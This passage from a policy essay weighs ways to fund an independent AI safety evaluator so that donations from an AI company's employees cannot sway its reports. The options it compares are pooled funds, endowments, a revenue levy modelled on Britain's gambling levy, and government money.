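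Funders can disclose conflicts too. *Request for Feedback*, a draft policy for the Long-Term Future Fund, let relatively few conflicts block a grant or exclude a fund manager from the decision, and relied on disclosure for the rest. A manager in a romantic relationship with an applicant, for example, had to withdraw. In a small field where many people know one another, stricter rules might leave nobody qualified to judge some applications. But disclosure works only if people do it, and many of the social media researchers with industry ties in the study by Bak-Coleman and colleagues had declared no competing interests.

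**Pooled funds.** Employees find it harder to punish one research group if they give to a pooled fund whose staff choose the grants. If the fund supports 25 evaluators, an engineer who objects to one evaluator's report cannot stop supporting that evaluator without also stopping her support for the other 24. This works only if donors cannot earmark their gifts or help choose the recipients. The fund should also sell donated shares quickly and promise grants for several years. Otherwise, a fall in the share price will affect evaluators as quickly as it would if employees gave to them directly.

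The AI Safety Fund pooled money from companies, but it stayed small, and the companies had no obligation to add more. Longview's funds pool gifts from individuals. The main drawback of pooling is that a few fund managers gain power over the whole field, and they may hesitate to support a group that offends most of their donors.

An **endowment** is money that a group invests so that it can pay for its work from the returns. At a 5% payout, an evaluator would need an $80 million endowment to replace $4 million a year in donations. Four early Anthropic employees with $20 million each in their donor-advised funds could provide it, but they would have to give their full balances at once. After that, they could not punish the evaluator by withholding money.

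The evaluator would need to sell the Anthropic shares and choose its new investments carefully, because an ordinary Nasdaq-100 index fund will soon own Anthropic and other AI companies. A crash in AI shares could also pull down the rest of the market, so even a careful endowment might lose some value.

Universities have used endowments for centuries, but AI safety research groups mostly rely on grants that last a few years. The $80 million could instead pay 160 researchers for a year, so setting it aside would be a large loss to donors who think the next few years matter most. A board with a guaranteed income may also keep funding work that no longer helps anyone. A much smaller reserve of $4 million would let the evaluator keep all its staff for a year after the employees stopped giving.

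Britain's compulsory levy on gambling companies is a useful precedent. They used to fund research and treatment for gambling harm through voluntary donations, and researchers complained that this gave the industry too much influence. In April 2025 the government replaced the donations with a levy of 0.1% to 1.1% of what the companies keep after paying out winnings. A fifth of the money goes to research and related programmes, mainly through the public body that funds British science.

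A similar levy of 0.1% on Anthropic's revenue would have raised about $16 million in the first half of 2026, more than the evaluator spends in a year. Anthropic could not withhold the money in response to a critical report, and an independent body could choose the grants. The amount raised would depend on sales instead of the share price, though a serious accident could reduce both. Only a legislature can impose the levy, and companies would lobby over the rate and who distributes the money. No government appears to have created such a levy for AI safety research.

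**Public funding.** Taxpayers are the natural source of money for a public good. METR already receives some government money, through support from the UK's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. In its policy recommendations on AI accountability, Anthropic itself has called for more government funding for research on testing AI models.

With public money, the evaluator would not depend on Anthropic's employees or its share price, but ministers can cut a budget or change its purpose. In June 2025, for example, the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a stronger focus on American competitiveness. A government that wants its own AI companies to succeed may also dislike a critical report. Income from several governments would reduce that risk.

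This evaluator's best option in the near term is probably a pooled fund that makes long grants, combined with a reserve and a published figure for how much it receives from each company's staff. A complete ban would convince outsiders more, and the evaluator should move towards one if it can replace the $4 million. Until then, it would lose eight of its 20 researchers under a ban.

None of these remedies would give the evaluator a right to enter Anthropic's offices or see its unreleased models. In the essay announcing the new arrangement for outside evaluators, Dario Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors can legally demand records, and a bank cannot make them leave, whereas METR's staff work at Anthropic with its consent. Until a law gives evaluators similar powers, Anthropic could at least guarantee access for a fixed period and let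 a public body read the evidence the company removes from their reports.
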